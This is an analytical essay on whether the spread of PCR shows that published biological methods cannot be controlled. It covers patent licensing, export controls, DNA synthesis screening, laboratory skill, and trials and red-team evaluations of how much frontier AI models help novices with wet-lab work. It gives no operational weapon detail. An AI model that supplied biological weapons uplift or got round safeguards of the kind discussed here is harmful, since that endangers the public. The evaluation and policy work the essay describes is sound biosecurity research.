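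The director of NIH concluded that a patent condition could not replace legislation but was justified while there was none. He recommended amending the government's patent agreements with universities so that every licensee would have to meet the containment standards in the guidelines. Stanford received this recommendation in March 1978.

The legal route for such a condition already existed. A blank licence form in Stanford University's *Invention Disclosure*, with sample entries from 1976, makes the licensee subject to all the terms of the university's agreement with the government. If the government had added a safety rule to that agreement, the rule would have applied to any company that signed the form. Stanford could also cancel the licence if the company broke a term and failed to remedy the breach within 90 days of a warning.

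The documents show that Stanford said it would impose the condition and that NIH recommended it, but not whether the final recombinant DNA licences contained it. Stanford's form was for exclusive licences, whereas the university licensed recombinant DNA non-exclusively, on separately drafted terms. Kramer (1981), in *Licensing Terms for Gene Patents*, reported that Genentech, Eli Lilly and other large companies had commented on numerous drafts, but mentioned no safety requirement. The National Research Council later described the licences as cheap, with "minimal riders". Those riders could have included a safety clause, but the description hardly suggests that one was prominent.

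A safety clause in Stanford's licences would have come late anyway. The first patent was not issued until December 1980, and the first companies signed up for licences in December 1981. Kramer notes that until then companies and universities had been using the technique without a licence. Stanford had no licence to withhold during the years when scientists were most worried about recombinant DNA, and NIH had begun to relax its guidelines by late 1978.

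Stanford also probably would not have noticed a breach. Its standard licence form let the university inspect a company's books once a year, but only to check the royalties. The form also required an annual report on progress towards commercial use, but did not provide for laboratory visits.

Yi finds little evidence that the patent regulated how anybody used the technique, and points to a breach of the guidelines in early 1977. A researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier molecule that NIH had approved but not yet certified. His group kept working with the results after discovering the mistake, and only later destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at about that time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The breach is a poor test of licensing, because no licences existed yet and the guidelines already applied directly to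 NIH-funded universities. But it suggests that a written rule would not have been enough without somebody checking on the laboratories.

### Who a patent could reach

Patent enforcement worked best on people who could be found and had something to lose. MJ Research, for example, had a website and a bank account. The scientists on Roche's list had published their methods under their own names and needed to keep publishing for their careers.

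Even respectable scientists sometimes refused to comply. When DuPont demanded licences for its patented "oncomouse", a mouse engineered to develop cancer, some researchers openly defied the company on principle, breeding their own and lobbying their universities not to sign.

A patent owner would have found it even harder to identify a person planning to hurt people. Such a person would not have published a methods section, and a claim for unpaid royalties would hardly have deterred them. They could also have bought the licensed enzyme, since Roche would have sold it to them. The PCR patents therefore never tested whether controls could stop a determined wrongdoer. Such a test would have required a supplier to find out who its customers were and turn some of them away, which neither Cetus nor Roche had any commercial reason to do.

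## What is controlled in biology: materials, equipment and published methods

Step 2 of the argument extends PCR's history to published methods in general. Governments control a good deal of biology, but mostly by regulating physical things, such as dangerous microbes, large equipment and, increasingly, synthetic DNA. Someone who knows a method well may still need a licence to buy the materials or equipment it requires. So step 2 could be true of reading about a method but not of carrying it out.

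### The Australia Group's equipment list

The Australia Group is an informal forum in which 42 countries and the European Union agree on which exports might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its members write the agreed lists into their own laws, so exporters need a licence to ship a listed item. Unlike Roche's licences for PCR, these export licences control access, because officials can ask who the buyer is and what they want the item for before granting one.

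The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers high-containment laboratories, fermenters of 20 litres or more, large filters and dryers, and some spraying equipment for aircraft. Most of this equipment is for containing microbes or producing them in bulk, and an ordinary genetics laboratory could work for years without buying any of it.

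Thermal cyclers are not on the list, nor were they on the Australia Group's 2022 version. This is probably because requiring a licence would have achieved very little. When the group turned to biology in the early 1990s, cyclers were already common, and engineers had shown that they could build their own from water tanks and valves.

The group also controls "technology" connected with the listed items. This includes blueprints, manuals and "technical assistance" such as training and consulting, even when given orally. The controls don't apply to basic scientific research, the minimum information needed for a patent application, or anything in the public domain, which means released without restrictions on passing it on. Under these rules, PCR would have been exempt as soon as *Science* published the 1985 paper.

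This exemption is good evidence for a narrow version of step 2. The governments that worry most about biological weapons have agreed not to restrict information that anyone can read. They may have done so because restricting it would be futile, but they also had reasons to protect free speech and open science, and those reasons don't imply that control is impossible.

The rules also treat teaching somewhat differently from publishing, so some help with a method may be restricted when its published description is not. For example, a company that trains a foreign customer to run a listed machine may need a licence for the training, even if good textbooks on the subject are widely available in university libraries.

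### The list that named PCR machines

Thermal cyclers once appeared on an international control list. The UN Security Council's *Goods review list* (2002) set out which civilian goods UN weapons inspectors had to evaluate before a sale to Iraq, which was then under sanctions. Its biological section includes "thermal cyclers designed for use in molecular biology", along with DNA sequencers and synthesizers. Even a PCR machine for an Iraqi hospital therefore needed a review.

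This is a real but small exception to the claim that nobody controlled access to PCR. It applied to one country, whose imports the UN was already watching, and it ended when the Security Council lifted most trade sanctions in 2003. The list is also not evidence that the reviews kept PCR from anyone, since a laboratory without a cycler could have gone back to water baths.

Still, the Iraq rule shows that governments could restrict PCR machines. They did so when they suspected a particular state of running a weapons programme, and otherwise didn't think it worth the trouble. Even for Iraq, where inspectors could hold up a machine, the drafters exempted published basic research and information in the public domain, so the PCR method remained freely available.

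### Controls on newer tools

Export controls have since moved towards machines that make DNA. A DNA synthesizer builds a strand from a sequence stored on a computer, so its owner doesn't need a sample of the DNA. In 2022 the Australia Group's list covered synthesizers designed to make continuous pieces longer than 1,500 nucleotides with an error rate below 5%. By October 2025 the group had lowered the length threshold to 500 nucleotides and dropped the error-rate condition. It had also added machines that make peptides, which are short chains of amino acids.

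The group extended the controls to some of the software for synthesizers in May 2021, and the US put the decision into law that October with a rule in the Federal Register (2021). The rule applies to software "capable of" designing and building working genetic elements from digital sequence data. One commenter on the draft objected that this wording was too broad, because an exporter might not know everything a program could do. The Commerce Department replied that a rule limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow.

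The Australia Group's terms exempt software in the public domain and software on general sale that buyers can install without much help. A developer can therefore take a program out of these controls by giving it away, so step 2 describes the law on software fairly accurately.

In January 2025 the US went further and restricted exports of instruments because of the data they produce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the change in *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025). The controls cover high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells at once, and mass spectrometers specially designed for studying proteins.

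Neither instrument makes anything dangerous. According to the rule, printed in the Federal Register of 16 January 2025, they are controlled because they generate large, high-quality biological datasets, which a hostile country could use to train AI systems for military purposes. Its examples of such purposes include human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces "and possibly biological weapons".

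The rule took effect immediately as an interim measure open to comment. Exports to a group of mostly allied countries need no licence, while BIS would normally refuse exports to the countries it is most concerned about. BIS expected the rule to add about 1,170 licence applications a year. The rule excluded instruments that the FDA had authorised as medical devices.

The rule controls a machine in order to control the data it produces, much as an export licence for a fermenter is meant to control the microbes grown in it. But the data are much easier to copy than the machine. If a laboratory in an allied country buys a cytometer and publishes its measurements, the licence requirement will not stop anyone from downloading them.

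Specialised instruments like these are better candidates for control than thermal cyclers ever were, because they have fewer manufacturers and people are unlikely to build them from ordinary parts with hand tools.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have also tried to control the use of a method directly, most famously with recombinant DNA. In July 1974, when the method was already in print, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with it until someone had assessed the risks. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method, were among the signatories.

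By most accounts, scientists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment suited to the estimated risk, but that some experiments should wait. The NIH guidelines of 1976 turned this approach into rules. They forbade a few kinds of experiment and specified the type of laboratory and host organism for the rest.

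NIH began to relax the guidelines after the feared hazards did not appear, and recombinant DNA became as ordinary as PCR. The guidelines were meant to keep dangerous microbes inside the laboratory while scientists learned more, not to stop the technique from spreading. They served that purpose reasonably well, despite lapses such as the San Francisco group's use of an uncertified DNA carrier in 1977.

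This is a counterexample to step 2 in its broad form. Rules governed who could do what with a published and extremely useful method, and most of the people who knew the method followed them. But compliance was easier to get because few laboratories could do the work, most of those in the US relied on the same funder, and many of the scientists were afraid of infecting themselves or their neighbours. The rules could hardly have restrained someone who wanted to cause an outbreak.

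### The dispute over the influenza papers

The dispute of 2011–12 was about publication. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had studied whether bird flu could come to spread between mammals and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

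The board had no power to censor the papers, but both journals held them back while the argument continued. Supporters of leaving out the details thought that publishing them might help someone start a pandemic. Opponents replied that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists could not check the results without knowing the methods.

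Anyone who wanted to withhold the details also had to decide who should still receive them. Public health laboratories in the countries with the most bird flu had an obvious claim, but no institution existed to vet applicants worldwide and send them the information securely. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay, partly because nobody could set up such a system quickly. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its position, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

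The Dutch government instead told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting controlled technology, so he needed an export licence. Fouchier disagreed because the European rules, like the Australia Group's, exempted basic scientific research. He applied anyway, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. Erasmus MC then challenged the requirement, which a Dutch court upheld in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied.

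The attempt to withhold a method ended with its publication in two of the most widely read journals in science, which seems to support step 2. But a licence requirement did hold up a scientific manuscript until officials approved it, and the government could have refused. The journals also waited for months before publishing. These controls worked, up to a point, because few people had the text, and they would have had almost no effect once the papers were published.

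Restricting the research was easier than restricting the papers. In January 2012 influenza scientists announced a 60-day halt to this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting about a year. The US government later stopped funding some similar work from 2014 to 2017, and addressed the subject again in a July 2026 policy. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, as saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". He also said that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting on high-risk work. A government can enforce such rules on people who need its money, even if they have already read the papers.

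### Synthesis screening

Many modern methods begin with an order for DNA, and synthesis screening controls access at that point. The supplier compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, a person reviews the order, and the supplier can ask questions, refuse the order or report it. A customer who knows every step of a published method may therefore still be unable to get the DNA.

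Companies that sell synthetic DNA can learn more about their customers' work than suppliers of PCR reagents ever could. A DNA order contains the sequence itself, which often reveals what the buyer is working on, whereas a buyer studying kelp and one studying anthrax can use the same Taq polymerase.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces US screening back to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis and companies started to think about misuse. Software for voluntary screening existed by the middle of that decade. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Recipients of life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met the framework. In May 2025 the president ordered officials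 to revise or replace the framework.

A new policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening replaced the old framework on 5 November 2026. Under the old framework, the government mostly relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary by the compliance-training company CITI Program. Under the new policy, the standards agency NIST will set requirements for screening systems and test whether the systems meet them. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep records for at least eight years.

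The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's penalties and gaps in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. These machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027.

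The policy's main gap is that it applies only to people and organisations that take federal money for life sciences. A privately funded company can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Many suppliers may screen everyone because it is simpler than sorting customers by funder, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

Closing that gap would take an act of Congress. A Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). A House bill followed on 31 August 2026 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening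 (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). NTI reported in mid-November that neither bill had passed and said it hoped the next Congress would combine them.

Britain and the European Union have taken different routes:

| Place | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US | National policy, November 2026 | Binds recipients of federal life sciences funding, in stages until October 2027 |
| US | Senate and House bills | Would bind suppliers generally, but Congress has not passed them |
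| UK | Government screening guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Would make screening compulsory, but needs approval from the European Parliament and member states |

Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. That seems plausible for large companies, but the rules wouldn't reach a small supplier that never sells to Americans.

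Scientists who study biosecurity welcomed the new US policy but did not think it was enough on its own. 王 (2026) reports three of their reactions in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder and hoped that companies would extend screening to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

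These controls would barely affect ordinary PCR. The US policy applies to orders of 50 nucleotides or more, and a typical PCR primer has about 20. The government checks what people might build with DNA but doesn't restrict the technique that nearly every laboratory uses to copy it, so it can screen some dangerous uses without vetting everyone who does PCR.

The effect of screening in practice is less clear. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify the right sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) repeats these targets, which suppliers presumably do not meet yet.

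### Physical supplies or software?

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the White House, argued in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024 that governments should regulate DNA orders and leave AI models alone, because knowledge is hard to contain and orders are easier to check. He called AI "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain" for preventing biological attacks.

Part of the case was that the danger seemed unproven. Ball doubted that language models gave people much beyond what they could find on the internet, and cited a RAND experiment in which people planning a hypothetical attack did no better with a model. That was evidence about the models of early 2024, and today's are far more capable. But the rest of the argument would hold even if the models were dangerous.

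Ball regards software as a form of knowledge, whose spread governments cannot easily control. The most advanced models soon become ordinary. The French company Mistral, for instance, had just released an open model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then about a year old, at a quarter of the size. A rule for the leading companies would therefore cover a given level of ability only for a while. A fine for using an unapproved model would not deter someone planning an attack, either. To keep unapproved models from everyone, Ball argued, the government would have to remove open models, training tools and scientific datasets from the internet, which would require something like China's Great Firewall.

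Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials as well as information, and a government can regulate specialised equipment without interfering much with speech or research. Ball therefore supported export controls on DNA synthesizers, compulsory screening of DNA orders, identity checks by data centres and by automated laboratories that take orders online, and diplomacy to spread these rules abroad.

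Ball thus accepts something close to step 2 for information but rejects it for materials. Rob Carlson, by contrast, doubts that restricting DNA synthesis would improve security at all. Someone who shares Ball's view of software could still think that biology has useful points of control, and that PCR is a misleading precedent for them because it needed so little that was rare.

Ball's argument is weaker where he demands that a rule for AI reach everyone. DNA screening doesn't reach everyone either, and Ball still thinks it worth having. A law that covered only the companies with the most capable models might similarly delay some people, for as long as those models were ahead of the free ones. How long that is, and how much harm the delay would prevent, are factual questions that can't be answered by comparing software with knowledge.

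Screening also depends on knowing what to look for, and AI could make that harder. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, notes that the main US list of regulated pathogens and toxins had only 63 entries, or about 150 counting items under export control. Screening against such lists will probably miss a harmful AI-designed sequence that resembles nothing on them. CSIS thought in 2025 that designing entirely new pathogens was still well beyond the best systems, but might be closer than it seemed.

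CSIS still recommends screening, but with systems that judge a sequence by what it is likely to do. It also wants safeguards on AI models, because it considers no single measure enough. A June 2026 article in Stuff complained that the screening bill then before Congress did not yet deal with AI-designed sequences that current methods miss, and NTI has asked Congress to have NIST test for them.

Even strong supporters of screening have become more cautious. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they had already had to change their plans because of AI and new laboratory techniques, and that screening might one day prove less robust than they had hoped. They are still pursuing it, but Sentinel has also started work on other points of control, including automated laboratories and contract research companies. Automated laboratories matter more than they did when Ball wrote. According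 to Stuff, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed 36,000 experiments and run them through an automated laboratory.

DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing sequences and by checking who the customer is. New designs mainly make the sequence comparison less reliable. The customer check works the same way for any sequence, including one newly proposed by an AI model, so a supplier that cannot tell what a piece of DNA does can still question an order from someone with no laboratory.

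## Instructions and laboratory skill

A person with a laboratory, the right materials and a published method may still fail to make it work, because written instructions leave out much of what experienced people know. In step 3 of the argument, help from an AI model counts as one more published method. If a model also supplies some of the missing skill, its users get something that readers of the 1985 *Science* paper did not.

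### PCR outside the textbook

In the decade after PCR's invention, the sociologists Jordan and Lynch interviewed scientists, managers, technicians and forensic case workers who used it in different kinds of workplaces. In *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique* (1998), they described PCR as a stable product with standard uses in many settings, but also as a "highly flexible and often problematic procedure". Lynch wrote in *A Sociology of Knowledge Machine* that people described PCR so differently that they often seemed to be talking about different techniques. These people worked in university laboratories, companies that did prenatal tests and a large government laboratory, among other places.

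Much of the difference probably came from the samples. A diagnostic laboratory usually has clean tissue from a known person and can repeat a test that goes wrong, while a forensic laboratory may have a stain that is old, contaminated or from several people, and too small for a second attempt.

In *New Jersey v. Williams*, a 1991 murder case that Lynch examined, prosecutors ordered a PCR test on blood from a car that police had found ten years earlier. The defence disputed PCR's reliability on forensic evidence, but not the biology behind it or its use in prenatal diagnosis. A California judge had already dismissed a similar objection, reasoning that research, medicine and forensics all used the same technique. The instructions were the same, but a technician could not learn from them how to get a trustworthy result from a bad sample.

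A protocol (the written instructions for a procedure) is incomplete even for routine work. Lynch (2002), in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, notes that molecular biologists know that protocols don't describe exactly what people do at the bench. Some protocols come from published manuals, while others are handwritten versions that belong to one laboratory or even one technician. Defence lawyers used the difference between protocol and practice when they cross-examined forensic staff.

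The publication of PCR mainly helped people who already worked in biology laboratories. They knew how to handle tiny volumes and keep samples clean, and they had colleagues to ask when a reaction failed. Nobody vetted PCR's users, but most had already learned laboratory work, usually alongside other people. The need for these skills unintentionally limited who could use PCR, but it did not stop skilled people with bad intentions.

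### How products replaced some of the skill

The need for laboratory skill became less of a barrier as companies turned PCR into a product. The National Science Foundation, which funded the sociologists' fieldwork, described PCR in its grant summary as an easy-to-use "black box" that companies were packaging for hospitals, forensic laboratories and researchers.

PCR still required somebody's skill, but the makers of thermal cyclers and kits could now apply that skill once for all their customers, who could get a result without knowing why the protocol worked.

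A manufacturer can only build solutions into a kit for problems it expects many customers to have. A kit for a common medical test can include proven primers and samples with known results for comparison. The New Jersey laboratory could not have learned from any kit how far to trust a ten-year-old bloodstain. The need for skill therefore fell most for standard jobs with a large market.

### The tacit knowledge argument

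Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. This concept is the basis of the main argument that published methods, or AI models trained on them, help attackers less than people fear.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who have studied past biological weapons programmes, are two of the argument's best-known proponents. They argue, broadly, that programmes with money, equipment and written procedures still struggled because much of the know-how belonged to particular people and teams. Newcomers had to learn it by working with those people, and it could disappear when a team broke up. If well-funded programmes struggled for this reason, a few people with downloaded instructions should have much more trouble.

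Secrecy and poor management also hold weapons programmes back, so it is hard to tell from history how much of the trouble came from missing skill. The usual objection to relying on this history is that those programmes used the tools of their time, and tools keep reducing the skill that biology requires. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that an attack by an individual with "minimal training, only determination and technology" is closer than policymakers assume. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that AI agents may increasingly coordinate biological tools, experimental planning and laboratory automation, which could put these capabilities within reach of more people.

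Both sides can find support in the history of PCR. The technique was laborious and unreliable at first, but became much easier within a few years because companies wanted to sell it to thousands of laboratories. No company sells a kit for making a weapon. An attacker could buy products for the ordinary parts of the work, but would still have to manage the parts for which no product exists.

Unlike a kit, an AI model can offer advice on a problem that no manufacturer foresaw. Researchers can test whether that advice makes up for a lack of experience.

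### A trial with 153 beginners

The most direct public test is the trial Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They consulted Vogel, among other experts, on its design. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The control group could search, read papers and watch videos, but could not post questions or message anyone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.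 Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA (a molecule closely related to DNA) with a quantitative form of PCR. Together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

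Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three middle tasks. Four people with models did so, compared with five without. The table gives rounded success rates, some calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% |
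| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA with PCR | 7% | 10% |
| All three middle tasks | 7% | 5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. The difference on the cell task came closest to significance, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the people who gave up, and because Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

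Other secondary results also favoured the models. People who had them succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, 21 of the steps had a higher completion rate in the model group. After the trial, the researchers added a statistical analysis that combined all five tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean the models did harm, to 2.62 times. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a "positive trend" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and that seems fair.

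The PCR task is especially relevant to the precedent. Forty years after Cetus published the method, about nine in ten beginners failed at a measurement based on it, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and access to the internet. The task was harder than ordinary PCR, because participants had to measure an unknown amount to within a factor of two. They also couldn't start it until the 23rd session, when many were busy with other tasks. Even so, the result counts against the idea that anyone who can read about PCR can do it. Models may have helped a little. In the model group, 14 people got as far as a correct set of reference measurements, compared with 7 in the other group, though this difference too could be due to chance.

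### Where the models helped and where they didn't

The models were fairly good at step-by-step instructions for keeping cells alive. They did worse on assembling DNA, where they had to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and often got both wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

Many participants also made limited use of the models. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach some laboratory skills better than text.

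The cell task was also easier than the researchers had expected. They thought it would depend on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half the control group succeeded. Videos and other online material therefore seem to convey some of what scholars have called tacit knowledge. Biologists in 1986 had no such material, so people following a published method today have more help than early users of PCR did, even without an AI model.

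### How much the result can settle

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one, and its non-significant result doesn't show that the models made no difference. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group would complete the three middle tasks. Outside experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% and 27%.

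A modest effect could still matter in a long project. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of getting each of five steps right. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A model that raises the chance at every step to 60% raises the chance of finishing to 0.6^5, or about 8%, so a 1.2-fold improvement at each step becomes a 2.5-fold improvement overall. The true gain would be smaller because real steps are not independent, since a careful person tends to do well at all of them. And if a beginner can never get one of the steps right, the chance of finishing stays at zero however much the model helps with the other four.

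The trial also made the work easier than it would be in real life. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do all three while avoiding attention.

The trial probably also underestimates current models, because it used models from mid-2025 or earlier and participants mainly typed questions to them. Some of the faults may be gone in newer systems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments, a task close to the one on which the 2025 models gave the worst advice. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from late 2026.

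Trials like this are slow and expensive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a pre-release model with internet access. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, vetted more than 2,000 by hand, and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", testers who play the attacker, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

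Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The September review suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more from a model, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey in which national security experts said AI's main threat was that it lowered the barrier for less-skilled people and states. But two of the five worrying cases that Anthropic reported disrupting between December and August involved researchers who wanted help with experiments on dangerous viruses. They presumably already have a good deal of laboratory skill, and no published trial of this size shows how much a model would add to it.

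### From test scores to real risk

Models do far better on tests that people can take at a computer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, but it did not make them perform like virologists.

Zhang and colleagues, who also used models from 2025, tested beginners on eight sets of written and programming problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, of whom ten did all the multiple-choice and short written work.

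The models working alone often scored higher than beginners who used them, so the beginners were apparently making the results worse. On a computer task, a user can avoid this by letting the model do the work, but in a laboratory somebody still has to handle the cells, unless the work goes to an automated laboratory or a contract research company.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of this whole field. Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years of work in and around biodefence, asked what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. A test score describes only the model's answers. Estimating the risk also requires knowing whether users could act on those answers and obtain the materials, and how many people want to try.

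Better tests could narrow only the first part of that gap. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. They found that many questions no longer help measure the latest models, as happens when every model gets a question right. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. That is a reason to take the progress seriously, but the link between those tasks and real attacks is still theoretical.

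In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody can check this estimate, but it suggests that the forecasters saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

### What developers have concluded

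A company has to decide how to treat a new model long before anyone could finish an eight-week trial of it. In July 2025, while the Cambridge trial was under way, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and it activated the matching safeguards.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

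In early September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came to the same conclusion about that model, which still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

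The CB-1 judgements do not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, because they concern newer models and people with some technical background. They are also about what a model could do for someone, whereas the trial counted how many beginners succeeded. A company that waited for proof of success before adding safeguards would add them too late.

The CB-2 judgements fit the tacit knowledge argument well. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the decision rested mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Experts develop these abilities largely through experience. Anthropic therefore seems to think that its best models can replace some of the skill needed for known weapons, but not yet the scarcer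 skill needed for new ones.

These are a company's judgements about its own products, and they depend heavily on the testers' opinions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also records an August update to the threshold for new weapons, so the latest judgements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

### Repeating instructions and coaching

A printed protocol gives every reader the same text, whatever goes wrong in their experiment. A model that only repeats or rewords such instructions is much like a published method, and step 3 is reasonable for that kind of help. Withholding such help would achieve little if people could easily find the same text by searching.

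When an early PCR reaction failed, a biologist could show the result to a colleague, who might recognise the fault and suggest what to change. Publishing the method did not provide this coaching. A model can try to provide it by looking at a result, working out the likely mistake and proposing the next attempt. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test of roughly this ability, in which a model proposes laboratory work, analyses the results and revises its ideas.

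Models may also be able to put some expert knowledge into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment with 456 people who had never tutored maths. They received models' accounts of expert know-how, the experts' own explanations, or neither. As the title indicates, the models explained the expertise better. But tutoring is mostly talk, which is easier to capture in text than the feel of a pipette or the look of a healthy cell.

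Present evidence suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped beginners to get started and probably to get further, but often couldn't tell them what to fix. If Anthropic's CB-1 judgements are right, the models of late 2026 are better at this, at least for people who already know some science. Step 3 is therefore weakest for the most capable models, which are also the ones that governments and companies most want to limit.

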